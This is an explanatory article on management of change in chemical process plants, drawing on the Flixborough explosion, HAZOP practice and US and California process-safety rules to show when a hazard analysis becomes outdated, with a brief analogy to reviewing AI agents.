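# Management of change and when to redo an outdated hazard analysis

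## The Flixborough explosion and why changes need review

A hazard analysis is a structured study of how a system could cause harm and what prevents it. It describes the system as it was, or as the drawings showed it, on the day of the study. Management of change (MOC) is a written procedure for reviewing and authorising a modification before it takes effect, partly to decide whether the earlier hazard analysis still holds. On 1 June 1974, a pipe that a maintenance team had designed and fitted within a few days tore loose at a chemical works at Flixborough, in North Lincolnshire, England, and 28 people died. The process industries, which handle flammable, explosive and toxic materials in bulk, developed MOC procedures in the decades that followed.

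### What a hazard analysis records

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a widely used form of hazard analysis. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe a team of about five to eight people, including designers and operating staff, who work through the plant's piping diagram one section, or node, at a time. For each node, the team takes a guide word, such as HIGH FLOW or REVERSE FLOW, and asks what could cause that deviation from the intended state, what would follow, which safeguards exist and whether the plant needs more. The team records the answers as one row of the minutes.

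The guidelines include a worked study of an invented refinery that recovers kerosene from dirty solvent. A gas furnace heats oil, and a pump circulates the hot oil through a heat exchanger, where it boils the kerosene for a distillation column. A controller reads the temperature in the column and opens or closes the furnace's gas valve to hold it steady. This is the row for low flow in the oil circuit, lightly reworded:

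| Guide word | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Recommendation | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low flow | Oil pump fails | Heat exchanger loses heat; controller opens the gas valve further; furnace temperature rises | None | Fit a flow sensor and alarm that shut off the furnace | Instrument engineer |

The danger comes from a controller that is working correctly. The column cools, so the controller adds heat, and the heat goes into a furnace that has lost its oil flow. This depends on where the temperature sensor is. If an engineer later moved the sensor to the oil line leaving the furnace, low flow would show up as hotter oil, the controller would cut the gas, and the row would be wrong. This change happens to help, but nobody could know that without rechecking the rows, and it might have made the hazard in another row worse.

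The same minutes record a change that did introduce a new hazard. The team noticed that oil expands as it heats and could burst a pipe, so it recommended a surge tank for the extra volume. A surge tank needs a vent, which lets in moist air. Water from the air condenses into the oil, and when the oil is reheated, the water flashes to steam and can explode. The team therefore had to add a row for contamination and recommend using nitrogen to keep the air out. It caught the problem because the study was still under way when the tank was added to the design. If someone had added the tank two years later, the team would have found the problem only by reviewing that node again.

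The New South Wales Department of Planning puts complete and up-to-date information first on its list of things that decide whether a HAZOP works. The department also advises teams to write down existing safeguards even where they want no further action, so that nobody later removes one through ignorance. An analysis's baseline is the recorded description to which it applies. The analysis is stale once the system or its surroundings no longer match that description or the assumptions behind it.

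AI agents raise the same problem. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, for example by running code or sending messages. Its design-time review, the safety assessment done before the agent goes into use, covers a specific model, set of tools and permissions, and environment. Any of these can change a week later. The chemical industry has faced this problem for much longer, and its lessons begin with a cracked reactor at Flixborough.

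### The crack and the by-pass

Nypro (UK) Limited's works made caprolactam, the raw material for nylon 6. From 1972, the first step was to oxidise cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, in a train of six reactors at 155°C and a working pressure of about 8.8 kg/cm² (1 kg/cm² is roughly one atmosphere). Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before it, so the liquid flowed through them by gravity. The reactors were joined by short 28-inch pipes with expansion bellows, which are corrugated steel sleeves that flex as hot metal expands. The main account of the explosion is the Court of Inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), which is based on 70 days of hearings and 173 witnesses.

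On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from Reactor 5. The next morning the plant manager measured a crack about six feet long in its outer shell. An earlier change had caused the crack. Staff had at some stage sprayed the reactor with cooling water to dilute small leaks of cyclohexane, and the water contained nitrates, which can crack steel under stress. Nypro's management did not know this. Understandably, no one saw hosing down a leak as a modification to the plant. Mundy, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, uses the spray to show that recognising a change is itself a problem. He also doubts that a change review would certainly have found the danger, because it might have needed both a chemist who knew the water and an engineer who knew how the shell could corrode.

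Managers and engineers met on 28 March and decided to remove Reactor 5, join Reactor 4 to Reactor 6 with a by-pass and restart. Of those present, only the area engineer was seriously concerned about restarting before anyone had found the cause of the crack or inspected the other five reactors. Nobody regarded the by-pass as more than routine plumbing, and nobody at the meeting noticed that its two ends would be at different heights.

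Nypro's works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer who should have noticed the problem, had resigned early in the year and had not yet been replaced. An electrical engineer was co-ordinating the department. The Court thought he was unqualified for this task and said Nypro should not have given it to him. The general works manager and the managing director were chemical engineers. Nypro knew of the weakness and had told its staff that they could call on a senior engineer at the National Coal Board, a part-owner of the company. According to Turney (2024), in *Lessons for Managers and Engineers Today*, nobody contacted that engineer while the work was going on. The engineer told the Court that he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors first.

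The openings were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on the site measured 20 inches. Staff checked that a 20-inch pipe could carry the flow and that a straight one could hold the pressure. Because the openings were at different heights, they welded three lengths of pipe into a dog-leg and bolted it between the two sets of bellows. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody consulted the relevant British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide, which said that two bellows must not sit out of line in the same pipe unless the pipe has adequate support.

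An appendix to the Department of Employment report explains the mechanics behind that warning. Pressure pushes on each end of the assembly with a thrust PA, where P is the pressure and A is the effective cross-section of the bellows. At Flixborough this thrust was about 38 tonnes. In a straight pipe the two thrusts act along the same line and balance, but in a dog-leg they act along parallel lines a distance 2e apart, which produces a turning moment of 2PAe. Only sideways forces at the bellows resist this moment. If the centres of the bellows are 2L apart, each sideways force is F = PAe/L, here about 2.8 tonnes. Bellows should carry no sideways force in normal service. Enough of it makes them buckle, which engineers call squirm, and the pipe between them can then fold at its welded corners.

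A proper support would have dealt with this, and the area engineer had sketched one that would be bolted to the pipe's flanges and fixed to the reactor plinth. Nobody built it, and he did not insist. The by-pass rested on scaffold poles meant to carry its weight during assembly, with nothing to hold it down or stop it moving sideways.

The Court found that nobody had knowingly put safety at risk, but that the wish to resume production had led people to overlook questions they would otherwise have asked. Stripping and examining the other reactors would have kept the plant shut for several days. The Court believed, though not with certainty, that someone would have noticed at least part of what was wrong with the pipe during that time.

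### Why the leak test proved little

With the by-pass in place, staff filled the system with nitrogen to about 4 kg/cm² and found a leak. They re-welded the pipe and tested it again, first at 4 and then at 9 kg/cm², and it did not leak. The plant was running by 4 am on 1 April.

The test pressure of 9 kg/cm² was slightly above the plant's working pressure of 8.8, but the safety valves opened at 11. The plant could reach pressures between 9 and 11, which the test had not covered, without any safety valve acting. The Court commissioned experiments and calculations on replicas of the assembly. The results indicated that, in a pipe at 160°C, close to the working temperature, squirm had a low chance of ending in a folded pipe and complete rupture at 9.1 kg/cm², an even chance at 9.7 and a high chance at 10.4. All three pressures lie between the test pressure and the valve setting, although the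 professor who presented the figures warned that they were not exact and that failure might come slightly earlier.

The test was also of the wrong kind. It checked for leaks before the plant had warmed up, and heat lowers the pressure at which the bellows give way. The British Standard required a strength test with water at 1.3 times the "design pressure". It did not make clear whether that meant the working pressure, which gives a test pressure of about 11.4 kg/cm², or the safety-valve setting, which gives 14.3, Turney's figure. Either test would have gone above 11 kg/cm², and the Court thought it would almost certainly have broken the assembly and so prevented the disaster. Testing with water is also safer, because water under pressure stores far less energy than gas. If the by-pass had burst during the nitrogen test, it could have killed the people running it.

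Control-room practice did not change after the modification. During start-up, at least one technician would let the pressure rise to 9.1 or 9.2 before venting the excess. The Court found no fault with this. On the original plant, no pressure under 11 was dangerous, and the safety valves relieved anything higher. With the by-pass installed, pressures below 11 could be dangerous, but nobody in the control room had any way of knowing this, so the operators kept following a practice that was safe only on the original plant.

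The by-pass held for two months. On 29 May Nypro shut the plant down to repair a leaking valve, and the restart began in the early hours of Saturday 1 June. Nitrogen was short, with no delivery due until midnight, and venting wasted it, so the operators had a reason to vent sparingly. Nobody knows exactly what happened in the last shift, because the explosion killed everyone in the control room and destroyed the records. According to the Court's reconstruction, the pressure climbed to about 9.2 again, this time with the reactors on either side of the by-pass at full temperature, making conditions more severe than ever before. The bellows squirmed, the pipe folded and tore away, and cyclohexane poured from two 28-inch openings. The vapour cloud exploded at about 4.53 pm with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. Of the 28 people killed, 18 were in the control room. Another 36 people on the site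 and at least 53 outside it were injured, and the blast damaged 1,821 houses and 167 shops and factories. Many more people would have been on the site on a weekday.

Advisers to Nypro argued that a nearby 8-inch pipe burst first and that a small explosion then brought down the by-pass. The Court rejected this as a long chain of improbable events, but the regulator's short summary, HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, still lists a fire on that pipe as a possible cause.

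A later theory has held up better, and it involves another change. According to Turney, Nypro switched off the reactor stirrers to save power during a miners' overtime ban in late 1973, saw no loss of efficiency and left them off. After the Court had reported, the industrial chemist Ralph King suggested that unmixed water in the system had met hot cyclohexane and boiled, which would have suddenly raised the pressure. Experiments for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in 2000 produced a rise of almost 4 bar this way, enough to exceed the safety-valve setting. That would explain why the pipe failed that day and not in April, and some writers think the idle stirrers contributed. The evidence that could settle the question burned with the control room. King himself thought such a surge would probably not have broken a sound plant, so the by-pass is still the weak point in his theory of the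 accident.

### What the Court asked for and what came later

The Court's central finding was that Nypro had put into a well-designed plant "a modification which destroyed its integrity". Its recommendations, in paragraphs 209 and 210 of the Department of Employment report, follow closely from that:

- Companies should design, build, test and maintain modifications to the same standards as the original plant.
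- After any significant modification to a pressure system that contains hazardous material, a person whom the authorities recognise as competent should inspect and test it before it goes back into use.
- The existing rules on modifying steam boilers should extend to such systems.
- The British Standard should say what "design pressure" means, and its water test should be compulsory.
- While an important post is vacant, managers should take special care over decisions that its holder would normally make or advise on.
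- Engineers should learn at least the elements of branches of engineering other than their own.

Writers now often credit Flixborough with giving rise to management of change, and Turney puts the need for such procedures first among the disaster's lessons. The credit is fair as history, but the Court wanted good engineering for altered pressure equipment and a qualified inspector at the end of the job. It did not recommend a general change procedure, and Mundy notes that the concept was not widely appreciated in 1974. Such an inspector would very probably have stopped the by-pass, but would have had no reason to look at the cooling water or the stirrers, since neither involved altering a pressure system. The Court did say that industry should pay attention to nitrate corrosion, but it did not present the nitrates as an example of a change that had escaped review.

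The two approaches also differ in timing. The Court's inspector arrives after the pipe is in place. The later procedures put the review before the work, while it is still possible to choose a different solution, and the review of a complex process change may include a new HAZOP. None of the Court's recommendations required anyone to check whether an existing hazard analysis was still true. The Court also left "significant" undefined, and regulators have been trying to define it ever since.

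The Department of Employment report is least convincing where the Court predicts that the coincidence of unlikely errors behind the disaster is very unlikely to recur. By the Court's own account, most of the errors came from the same hurry and the same vacant post, so they were hardly independent, and neither of those conditions is rare. Mundy points out that temporary equipment has figured in many accidents since, including the 1984 gas release at Bhopal, which involved a changed cleaning plan and a temporary water hose.

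### From Flixborough to the Seveso directives and the US rule

The Flixborough explosion led directly to new law in Britain. Williams (1992), an HSE official, explains in *Major Hazards* that HSE set up a group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, because of the accident. The committee's first report, in 1976, proposed to identify dangerous sites, make their operators assess and control the risks, and limit the harm if control failed. Britain had begun to turn these proposals into regulations when the European Community decided to legislate as well, after further accidents at Beek in the Netherlands in 1975 and Seveso in Italy in 1976. CORDIS's *Control of major accident hazards involving dangerous substances* lists all three accidents as the background to the resulting 1982 directive, usually called the Seveso directive. British regulations put it into effect in 1984 and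 required operators of the larger sites to write a safety report on their hazards and precautions. Seveso II replaced the first directive in 1996, with its own test for when a modification is significant enough to require a review of the safety report.

Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules* attributes the American rule to a 1989 accident at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, so any influence from Flixborough was indirect. Congress then listed the duties that the rule had to contain. According to *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals (§1926.64)*, from the federal workplace-safety agency OSHA, these included written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and facilities. OSHA issued the final rule on 24 February 1992, to take effect on 26 May (OSHA, 1992). In the meantime, it received petitions against parts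 of the rule and postponed four provisions, including management of change, until 26 August while it considered the petitions.

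## What counts as a change in a process plant

People have to notice a change before they can review it. Paragraph (l) of the US rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119), lists the kinds of change that an employer's procedures must cover and exempts one kind of replacement. Appendix C to the rule contains nonbinding guidelines, which provide most of the useful examples.

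### The five classes of change

Under paragraph (l)(1), an employer must have written procedures for managing changes to:

- process chemicals, such as a different solvent
- technology, meaning the way the process runs, for example its production rate, catalyst or operating conditions
- equipment, which in Appendix C takes in instruments, alarms and computer programs
- procedures
- facilities, meaning the buildings, containers or equipment that contain a process, if the change affects a covered process

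Broadly, a covered process is one that involves a listed chemical above a set quantity, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid in one place.

OSHA gives its reasons for the paragraph in the preamble to the final rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). Many of the incidents it had reviewed resulted from some kind of change, and the one it named was Flixborough. OSHA had that British explosion in mind when it wrote this part, though later American accidents may have prompted the rule as a whole.

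Congress had asked for four of the five classes. The fifth, procedures, came from Air Products and Chemicals, which complained that the draft covered only physical changes and argued that a modified operating procedure deserved the same scrutiny as a modified pipe. OSHA replied that it had always intended to cover procedures, and added the word.

Other companies wanted a narrower list. The oil company Amoco asked OSHA to leave out changes to facilities that have no bearing on safety, and the American Iron and Steel Institute pointed out that a steel mill's building can be so large that much of it could change without affecting the process inside. OSHA agreed and limited the class to changes "that affect a covered process". This is sensible, but someone has to judge the effect of a change before any review has begun. The definition of a facility also leaves a gap. If a contractor puts up a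 temporary office next to a reactor, the office contains no process, so on a literal reading it is not a facility, yet an explosion could then kill many more people. The hazard analysis has to address siting, and the new office would make that part of it out of date.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule, 40 CFR 68.75. OSHA's *Process Safety Management (PSM); Stakeholder Meeting* (2022) explains that Congress made OSHA responsible for protecting workers and EPA for protecting the surrounding community. The EPA rule, as given in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of change* (2014), has the same five classes and exemption, but with "stationary sources" in place of "facilities". EPA amended its wider programme in 2017 and 2019, but FindLaw's copy of the rule, marked as current in January 2025, still has this wording.

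### Replacement in kind and the written baseline

Plants replace gaskets, bolts and valves all the time, and paragraph (l) exempts "replacements in kind". OSHA did not argue for the exemption in its 1992 discussion of the paragraph, and the companies it quoted objected only that the draft left the term undefined. Johnson Wax said that if OSHA had a specific situation in mind, it should be able to explain it. Exxon offered a definition and warned that without one, people might think the term meant the same brand and model number. OSHA adopted Exxon's wording almost exactly, defining a replacement in kind as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification".

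If the new part meets the specification that the old one was supposed to meet, the plant still matches its description and the hazard analysis still applies. The definition of a replacement in kind compares the new part with that specification rather than with the part that was removed. If a previous crew fitted the wrong valve, an exact copy of that valve is not a replacement in kind, although it will look like an obvious one to the person holding both.

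Everything therefore depends on what the plant has written down. Paragraph (d) of the rule requires employers to compile "process safety information" before they carry out a process hazard analysis (PHA), the form of hazard analysis that the rule demands. This information is the baseline for the analysis, and it has three parts:

- **Chemicals:** their toxicity, reactivity and corrosivity, and what happens if someone mixes the wrong ones.
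- **Technology:** a flow diagram, the process chemistry, the largest intended inventory, the safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperature and pressure, and the consequences of going outside them.
- **Equipment:** the materials of construction, the piping and instrument diagrams, the design of the relief system, the codes used, and safety systems such as interlocks, which stop or block an operation automatically when conditions become unsafe.

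When a change alters any of this information, paragraph (l)(4) requires the employer to update it. Otherwise, the next change will be compared with an outdated description of the plant. At old plants, the original technical information may be lost, so the rule lets employers develop it again alongside the hazard analysis. That is probably unavoidable, but a team reconstructing the records from the current plant may include earlier, unreviewed changes in the baseline as if they were part of the original design.

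### Two valves and a temperature

Suppose a valve in the hot-oil line of the example kerosene refinery starts to leak. Its specification calls for a 4-inch carbon-steel gate valve with a stated pressure and temperature rating. If the crew fits an identical valve, or another manufacturer's valve that meets every line of the specification, the change is a replacement in kind and needs no change review.

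Now suppose the storeroom has only a stainless steel valve of the same size. This valve does not meet the specification, and Appendix C lists a change in materials of construction among the equipment changes that need managing. Stainless steel resists rust better than carbon steel, but some grades crack under stress when chlorides are present, so the new valve could fail in a way that the hazard analysis did not cover.

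If the specification had given only the size, type and rating, the stainless valve would have satisfied it, and so would a valve made of an alloy that the oil attacks. The vaguer the specification, the more replacements are exempt from change review. The rule's paragraph on mechanical integrity also requires employers to make sure that spare parts are "suitable for the process application", whether or not they are replacements in kind. A careful storekeeper or engineer might reject the wrong alloy on that ground, but would have to think of the problem without a change review.

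For operating conditions, a change means going outside the safe limits in the process safety information. Appendix C states that any operation outside those limits needs review and approval under the written procedure, but that operators must have the flexibility to operate within them. Suppose the limits for the oil are 240°C and 280°C, and operators normally hold it at 260°C. Running at 290°C is a change, but letting the oil reach 270°C for an afternoon is not.

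The case is different when a manager makes 270°C the permanent target to recover more kerosene. The same appendix lists "changes in operating conditions to improve yield or quality" among changes in technology, with no exception for those inside the limits. If the operating procedure specifies 260°C, the manager is also changing a procedure. The better reading is that the limits let the person controlling the process adjust it from hour to hour, but that a lasting change within them still needs a review. The limits may also be out of date, as the pressure limit at Flixborough was after the by-pass was installed.

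### Temporary and emergency changes

People often skip the review of a change they expect to reverse soon. A bulletin for plant workers from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012) describes a plant where the filter on a pump's inlet kept plugging and staff needed to monitor the pressure. To save time, they used tubing to connect a pressure transmitter to the existing gauge connection. The tubing did not meet the design codes, and nobody carried out a change review. The pump's vibration made the gauge at the end of the tubing swing back and forth. Once the plugging was fixed, the plant no longer needed the transmitter, but nobody removed it. About three years after the installation, the tubing ruptured. Material at 360°C leaked out and caught fire, and the fire destroyed the plant.

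The plant could have avoided this by reviewing the tubing at the start and rejecting it, or by removing the transmitter once the filter was fixed, since the transmitter had no other purpose. A record of the temporary change would have given someone a reason to remove it. AIChE recommends giving every temporary modification an expiry date and carrying out another review for its removal. Appendix C also advises employers to set a time limit, because temporary changes tend to become permanent, and to use the change procedure to check that the plant has returned to its original condition.

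Emergency changes are not exempt either. The procedures must address the required matters "prior to any change", and OSHA recorded no comments on that provision in 1992, so apparently no company asked for an exception. Following an emergency shutdown procedure is not a change, since the rule already requires such procedures, but improvising a clamp for a leaking pipe usually is. A plant that wants to make such changes quickly at night must therefore include a fast approval route in its procedure beforehand and have someone available to authorise the work.

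Companies did win some flexibility in a neighbouring paragraph of OSHA's rule. The draft required employers to correct deficient equipment "before further use", and several firms objected that a hurried shutdown has its own dangers. OSHA now allows a plant to keep running if it takes the necessary steps to assure safe operation and makes the repair in a safe and timely manner. But interim steps such as a clamp or a lower operating pressure may themselves be changes. California's separate rule for oil refineries, the Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, is more explicit. It requires change procedures to cover temporary repairs, which it defines to include repairs made before a leak starts.

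### Alarms, software and staff

Changes to alarms and software are easy to miss because the plant looks the same afterwards. OSHA clearly intends them to count, since Appendix C lists "computer program revisions and changes in alarms and interlocks". Suppose the low-flow alarm that shuts off the kerosene refinery's furnace trips too often, and a technician spends a few seconds at a keyboard lowering its setting. The sensor and wiring are unchanged, and the piping diagram is still correct, but the furnace may now overheat before the alarm acts. The change has removed the protection against one of the hazards in the study.

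Paragraph (l)(1) does not mention staffing or organisation. In *Management of Organizational Change*, Fairfax (2009), then OSHA's director of enforcement programmes, told the agency's regional offices that a merger, reorganisation or budget cut needs a change review if it causes, or could reasonably cause, a change in one of the five classes. If a company cuts the number of operators, those who remain may be unable to follow the existing procedures, so the procedures have to change. If it cuts the maintenance budget, it may have to inspect equipment less often, which changes the maintenance procedures. Replacing corporate staff who have nothing to do with operations or maintenance does not need a review.

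This is a reasonable way to stretch a rule that does not mention organisation, and Fairfax said explicitly that he was not adding to it. But it works badly when staff change and the paperwork stays the same. He included changes in "staff experience" among his examples, but his general test still requires an effect on chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities. None of these had to change when Nypro's works engineer left, though the company had lost the person most likely to object to the by-pass.

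The California Department of Industrial Relations explicitly includes organisation in its definition of a change. It requires a separate written assessment before a refinery reduces staffing, lowers the classification of employees, changes the length of shifts or increases employees' responsibilities by 15% or more. The wording leaves it unclear whether the 15% applies only to responsibilities or to the whole list. A team does the assessment, which must consider human factors such as fatigue and task complexity, and the refinery manager must certify it. The requirement applies only to changes that last more than 90 days and affect operations, engineering, maintenance, health and safety, or emergency response. It would not cover a key post left empty for two months while the company recruits.

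The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025) proposes narrowing the definition of a "major change", which requires extra analysis. At present, any alteration that introduces or worsens a process safety hazard qualifies. Under the proposal, it would also have to take the operation outside its established safe limits, so a refinery could worsen a hazard within those limits without making a major change. The general definition of a change, which includes organisational changes, would stay the same. The department scheduled a public hearing for 15 January 2026 and had listed no effective date by July.

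Industry had recognised the problem of organisational change well before the 2009 memorandum. In 1998 the Chemical Manufacturers Association published *Management of Safety and Health During Organizational Change*, a tool kit for companies going through it. Federal OSHA proposed in 2022 to clarify that paragraph (l) covers organisational changes. The agency was still doing research and analysing comments in August 2026, according to its status page, *Process Safety Management Rulemaking*.

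### Changes that nobody declares

All of this assumes that someone fills in a form. Appendix C advises employers to establish "means and methods to detect" changes, but paragraph (l) does not require them to look for changes. Other parts of the rule do create occasions when someone might notice one.

Physical work goes through the most checkpoints where someone could notice a change. A crew needs a permit to weld on or near a covered process and must follow safe-work practices before opening a pipe, so whoever authorises the job can ask whether it will alter the plant. Employers must certify every year that their operating procedures are current, which may reveal a change in practice, though perhaps many months late. They must also inspect and test alarms and interlocks. A test might expose an alarm setting that a technician has changed, but only if the tester compares it with a record of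 the old setting rather than just confirming that the alarm sounds. The rule has no comparable checkpoint for the loss of an experienced engineer.

However, seeing the work is not enough if nobody recognises it as a change. A form would not have helped with the by-pass or the cooling water at Flixborough, because nobody would have thought to fill it in. It is safer to ask the person who authorises a job "does this match the specification?" than "is this a change?", because they can check the answer in a document. This question still depends on a good specification, and it cannot catch gradual drift, in which no single step seems worth checking.

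Inspectors face the same difficulty, because a company's change forms record only the changes that somebody recognised. Oregon OSHA's *National Emphasis Program (NEP)* (1993), a directive revised in 2018, warns that employers may have an extensive written programme but not carry it out properly. It instructs inspectors to check practice as well as paperwork, and lists current equipment replacement and maintenance among the factors for choosing which process to examine. Comparing a month of maintenance orders with the change forms for the same month would be a fairly direct test of how many changes the procedure misses.

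A hazard analysis can become outdated even when the plant has not changed. A chemist may discover that two substances react, or a professional body may tighten an engineering standard. Paragraph (l) does not require the employer to respond to either, because its five classes of change all concern alterations to the plant or its procedures. Two of the amendments OSHA put forward in 2022 would help by requiring employers to evaluate updates to accepted engineering practice and keep their process safety information continuously up to date.

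## How a plant reviews a change and redoes part of its hazard analysis

Once someone has recognised a change, the plant uses a written request to track it from proposal to startup. Somebody describes the change and screens it, a reviewer chooses a method of analysis, a team applies the method, and a manager approves or rejects the result. Staff then update the documents, train the people affected, check the finished work and close the file. The details differ between companies. HSE, the British regulator, notes in *Plant modification / Change procedures* that no general guidance specifically covers plant modification and that most companies write their own procedures.

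### The request and its five matters

Paragraph (l)(2) of the US rule in the Code of Federal Regulations lists five matters that the procedure must address before any change:

- the technical basis for the change, meaning why it should work
- its impact on safety and health
- any modifications to operating procedures
- the time period necessary for the change
- who has to authorise it

Only one of the five is about hazards. It requires the employer to address the change's impact on safety and health, but paragraph (l) does not require a new PHA or specify a method or a team. Paragraph (e), which governs the PHA, lists the acceptable methods and requires a team with expertise in engineering and operations, including someone who knows the process and someone who knows the method. For a change, a one-page form completed by one engineer might be enough to comply.

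The French accident bureau BARPI, in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019), advises companies to update the relevant risk analysis with every modification, and to carry one out if none exists.

Appendix C to the US rule suggests that a change form include the purpose of the change, its duration if temporary, and its effects on drawings, maintenance and training. Reviewers also need to see exactly what they are approving, so Mundy recommends a written description, supporting calculations and copies of the official drawings marked up to show every part of the change. He also warns against settling on a solution before studying the problem and the alternatives. If reviewers then find a fault in the chosen design, the process has to start again, which is a problem if the plant is already losing production.

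### Choosing a checklist, a what-if study or a HAZOP

Some of the earliest advice was to do a thorough HAZOP of even minor modifications and changes in operating conditions. Turney reports in *Flixborough* that this advice appeared in the first issue of a British safety journal, published in the months after the Flixborough explosion. A plant that makes hundreds of changes a year would struggle to follow it, because each HAZOP takes up a whole team's time. Mundy points out that an inefficient change process can delay safety improvements or tempt people to bypass it.

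Reviewers now usually choose a method to suit the change. With a checklist, one person works through fixed questions, such as whether a new material can withstand everything in the pipe. This is quick, but it finds only the hazards that the list's author thought of. In a what-if study, a small team writes its own questions about the change, so the result depends heavily on who is on the team. A HAZOP takes the longest, but its guide words make the team consider deviations that nobody was worried about.

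Appendix C suggests that a checklist may be enough if the impact is "minor and well understood", as long as an authorised person reviews it and the people affected hear about the change. For a more complex or significant design change, it suggests a hazard evaluation, with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. HSE advises companies to write down how they decide what level of HAZOP a change needs, if any. They should consider the degree of hazard, the extent of the change, the worst accident it could cause, and earlier HAZOPs of the same equipment. HSE wants a competent person other than the HAZOP chairman to make this decision, presumably so that nobody decides whether to hold a study they would have to run.

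In the example kerosene refinery, a checklist would probably be enough for the stainless steel valve, as long as it covers cracking. Raising the oil temperature permanently from 260°C to 270°C should get at least a what-if study, because it affects the furnace, the heat exchanger and the distillation column together. A new pipe that reroutes the hot oil needs a HAZOP.

The weakness of this process is that the reviewer has to estimate the hazard before anyone has analysed it. BARPI describes a French plant that switched to a new supplier of aluminium hydroxide in 2013. The company tested the new powder mainly for grain size and did not measure how much heat it gave off when it reacted. It was more reactive than the old powder, and five minutes after a technician added it to a reactor, two tonnes of hot material shot out. Technicians had noticed the stronger reaction in earlier batches, but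 nobody had reported it. HSE's question about the worst possible accident is useful because people can often answer it without knowing what might cause it. Nobody at Flixborough suspected the by-pass, but they could have worked out that the reactors held enough cyclohexane to destroy the site.

Competent technical work can also miss the hazard. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) gives an example in its 2001 bulletin *Management of Change*. In October 1998, about three months after CONDEA Vista's detergent-chemicals plant in Baltimore changed its catalyst, sludge blocked the bottom outlet of a reactor. A chemist tested a sample and found that it reacted with water, giving off gas and heat. He and an engineer calculated that a large amount of water, added quickly, would absorb the heat and dissolve the sludge. Staff added the water, the temperature reading rose by 5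 to 10°C and levelled off, and the two men went home.

The thermometer was in a stagnant pipe and did not show the temperature in the reactor. That evening, a shift supervisor left a one-line instruction to clear the blockage with steam. He meant a short burst, but the night shift applied steam continuously, and within minutes the reactor exploded. Four people were injured. The chemist and the engineer had looked carefully at whether their plan would work. A what-if team would also have asked what would happen if the water stopped halfway, or if the thermometer was wrong. The CSB thought a hazard analysis of the procedure could have helped identify the dangers.

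### Which nodes to reopen

A team does not have to repeat the whole HAZOP for every change, but it has to look beyond the modified equipment. HSE warns that a change may affect quite remote parts of the plant and advises reviewers to consider all of them. It gives no rule for deciding which parts need a new study.

A reasonable approach is to trace everything that crosses the boundary of the altered node: liquid, gas, heat, pressure, control signals, and shared services such as nitrogen and drains. If the change could alter what a neighbouring node receives, the team reopens that node and then checks its neighbours in the same way. The team should also search the old minutes for every row that relies on the altered equipment as a safeguard, because some of those rows may belong to nodes with no direct pipe connection to the equipment.

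The reviewers also need to know about other changes since the last study. BARPI gives the example of a petrol tank at a French depot with a floating roof, which rests on the liquid and rises and falls with it. In the 1990s, the depot fitted two extra valves with struts longer than the roof's support legs, and added automatic closures to the roof's drain without rechecking how much water the drain could carry. In 2014, heavy rain collected on the roof while it was low in the tank. The roof sagged until a valve touched the tank floor and opened, and petrol flowed in and made the roof sink faster. The change to the drain had made sagging more likely and the longer struts had made it more dangerous, but someone who compared each change only with the original design could easily have approved both. Appendix C advises employers to keep copies of changes where hazard-analysis teams can find them.

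Reopening selected rows also leaves the first team's mistakes in the study. In 2013, a smell from a chemical plant in France spread as far as Paris and southern England. Sixteen years earlier, the company had moved a tank from another unit without reviewing the change. The tank still had a stirrer and insulation that the new process did not need. Someone started the stirrer by accident, and friction slowly heated the contents until they decomposed at around 110°C. If the company had reviewed the change, it might have removed the stirrer. But the decomposition was missing from the plant's risk analysis, so a reviewer who relied on that analysis would have had little reason to worry about extra heat.

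Baybutt (2016), in *Process Safety Incidents*, examined 68 completed CSB investigations and found deficiencies in the PHA in every case where the company had done one. Some of the teams had missed the accident that later happened. These findings suggest that a team reopening a row should check the original reasoning as well as the effect of the change. They don't show that all PHAs are equally bad, because an accident is more likely where the analysis was poor.

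### An illustration: a by-pass around a surge tank

This example and its figures are invented. Suppose oil returning from the heat exchanger in the kerosene refinery passes through the surge tank before it reaches the pump. The tank has a small leak at a weld. The maintenance manager proposes to fit a by-pass between the tank's inlet and outlet pipes, close the valves on both sides of the tank, and repair the tank while the plant runs. The plant will have to shut down briefly to fit the by-pass, which will stay in place for ten days.

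The by-pass is not a replacement in kind, and the worst accident is a large release of oil at 260°C near a furnace, so the reviewer asks for a HAZOP of the affected nodes. The team redoes the analysis of the surge tank, including its piping and nitrogen supply. It also redoes the analysis of the return line from the heat exchanger, because the line's pressure depends on the tank, and of the node containing the pump and furnace, because the tank supplies that node with oil. It does not redo the analysis of the distillation column, because the column should receive the same amount of heat as before.

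| Node | Deviation | Earlier safeguard | What the by-pass changes | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return line and surge tank | High pressure during warm-up | Free space in the tank | The closed valves cut off the space, so the oil cannot expand | Connect a temporary expansion vessel with a relief valve before heating |
| Pump and furnace | Low flow after a leak | Low-level alarm on the tank | The isolated tank stays at the same level, so the alarm never sounds | Fit a low-pressure alarm at the pump inlet; test the furnace's low-flow shut-off |
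| Surge tank | Flow to the wrong place | Plant is cold whenever a crew opens the tank | Hot oil could leak through a closed valve onto the repair crew | Bolt solid plates into both pipes during the shutdown |
| Surge tank, on return to service | Contamination with water | Nitrogen keeps out moist air | Air and cleaning water enter during the repair and could later flash to steam | Dry the tank, refill it with nitrogen and check for water before reconnecting it |

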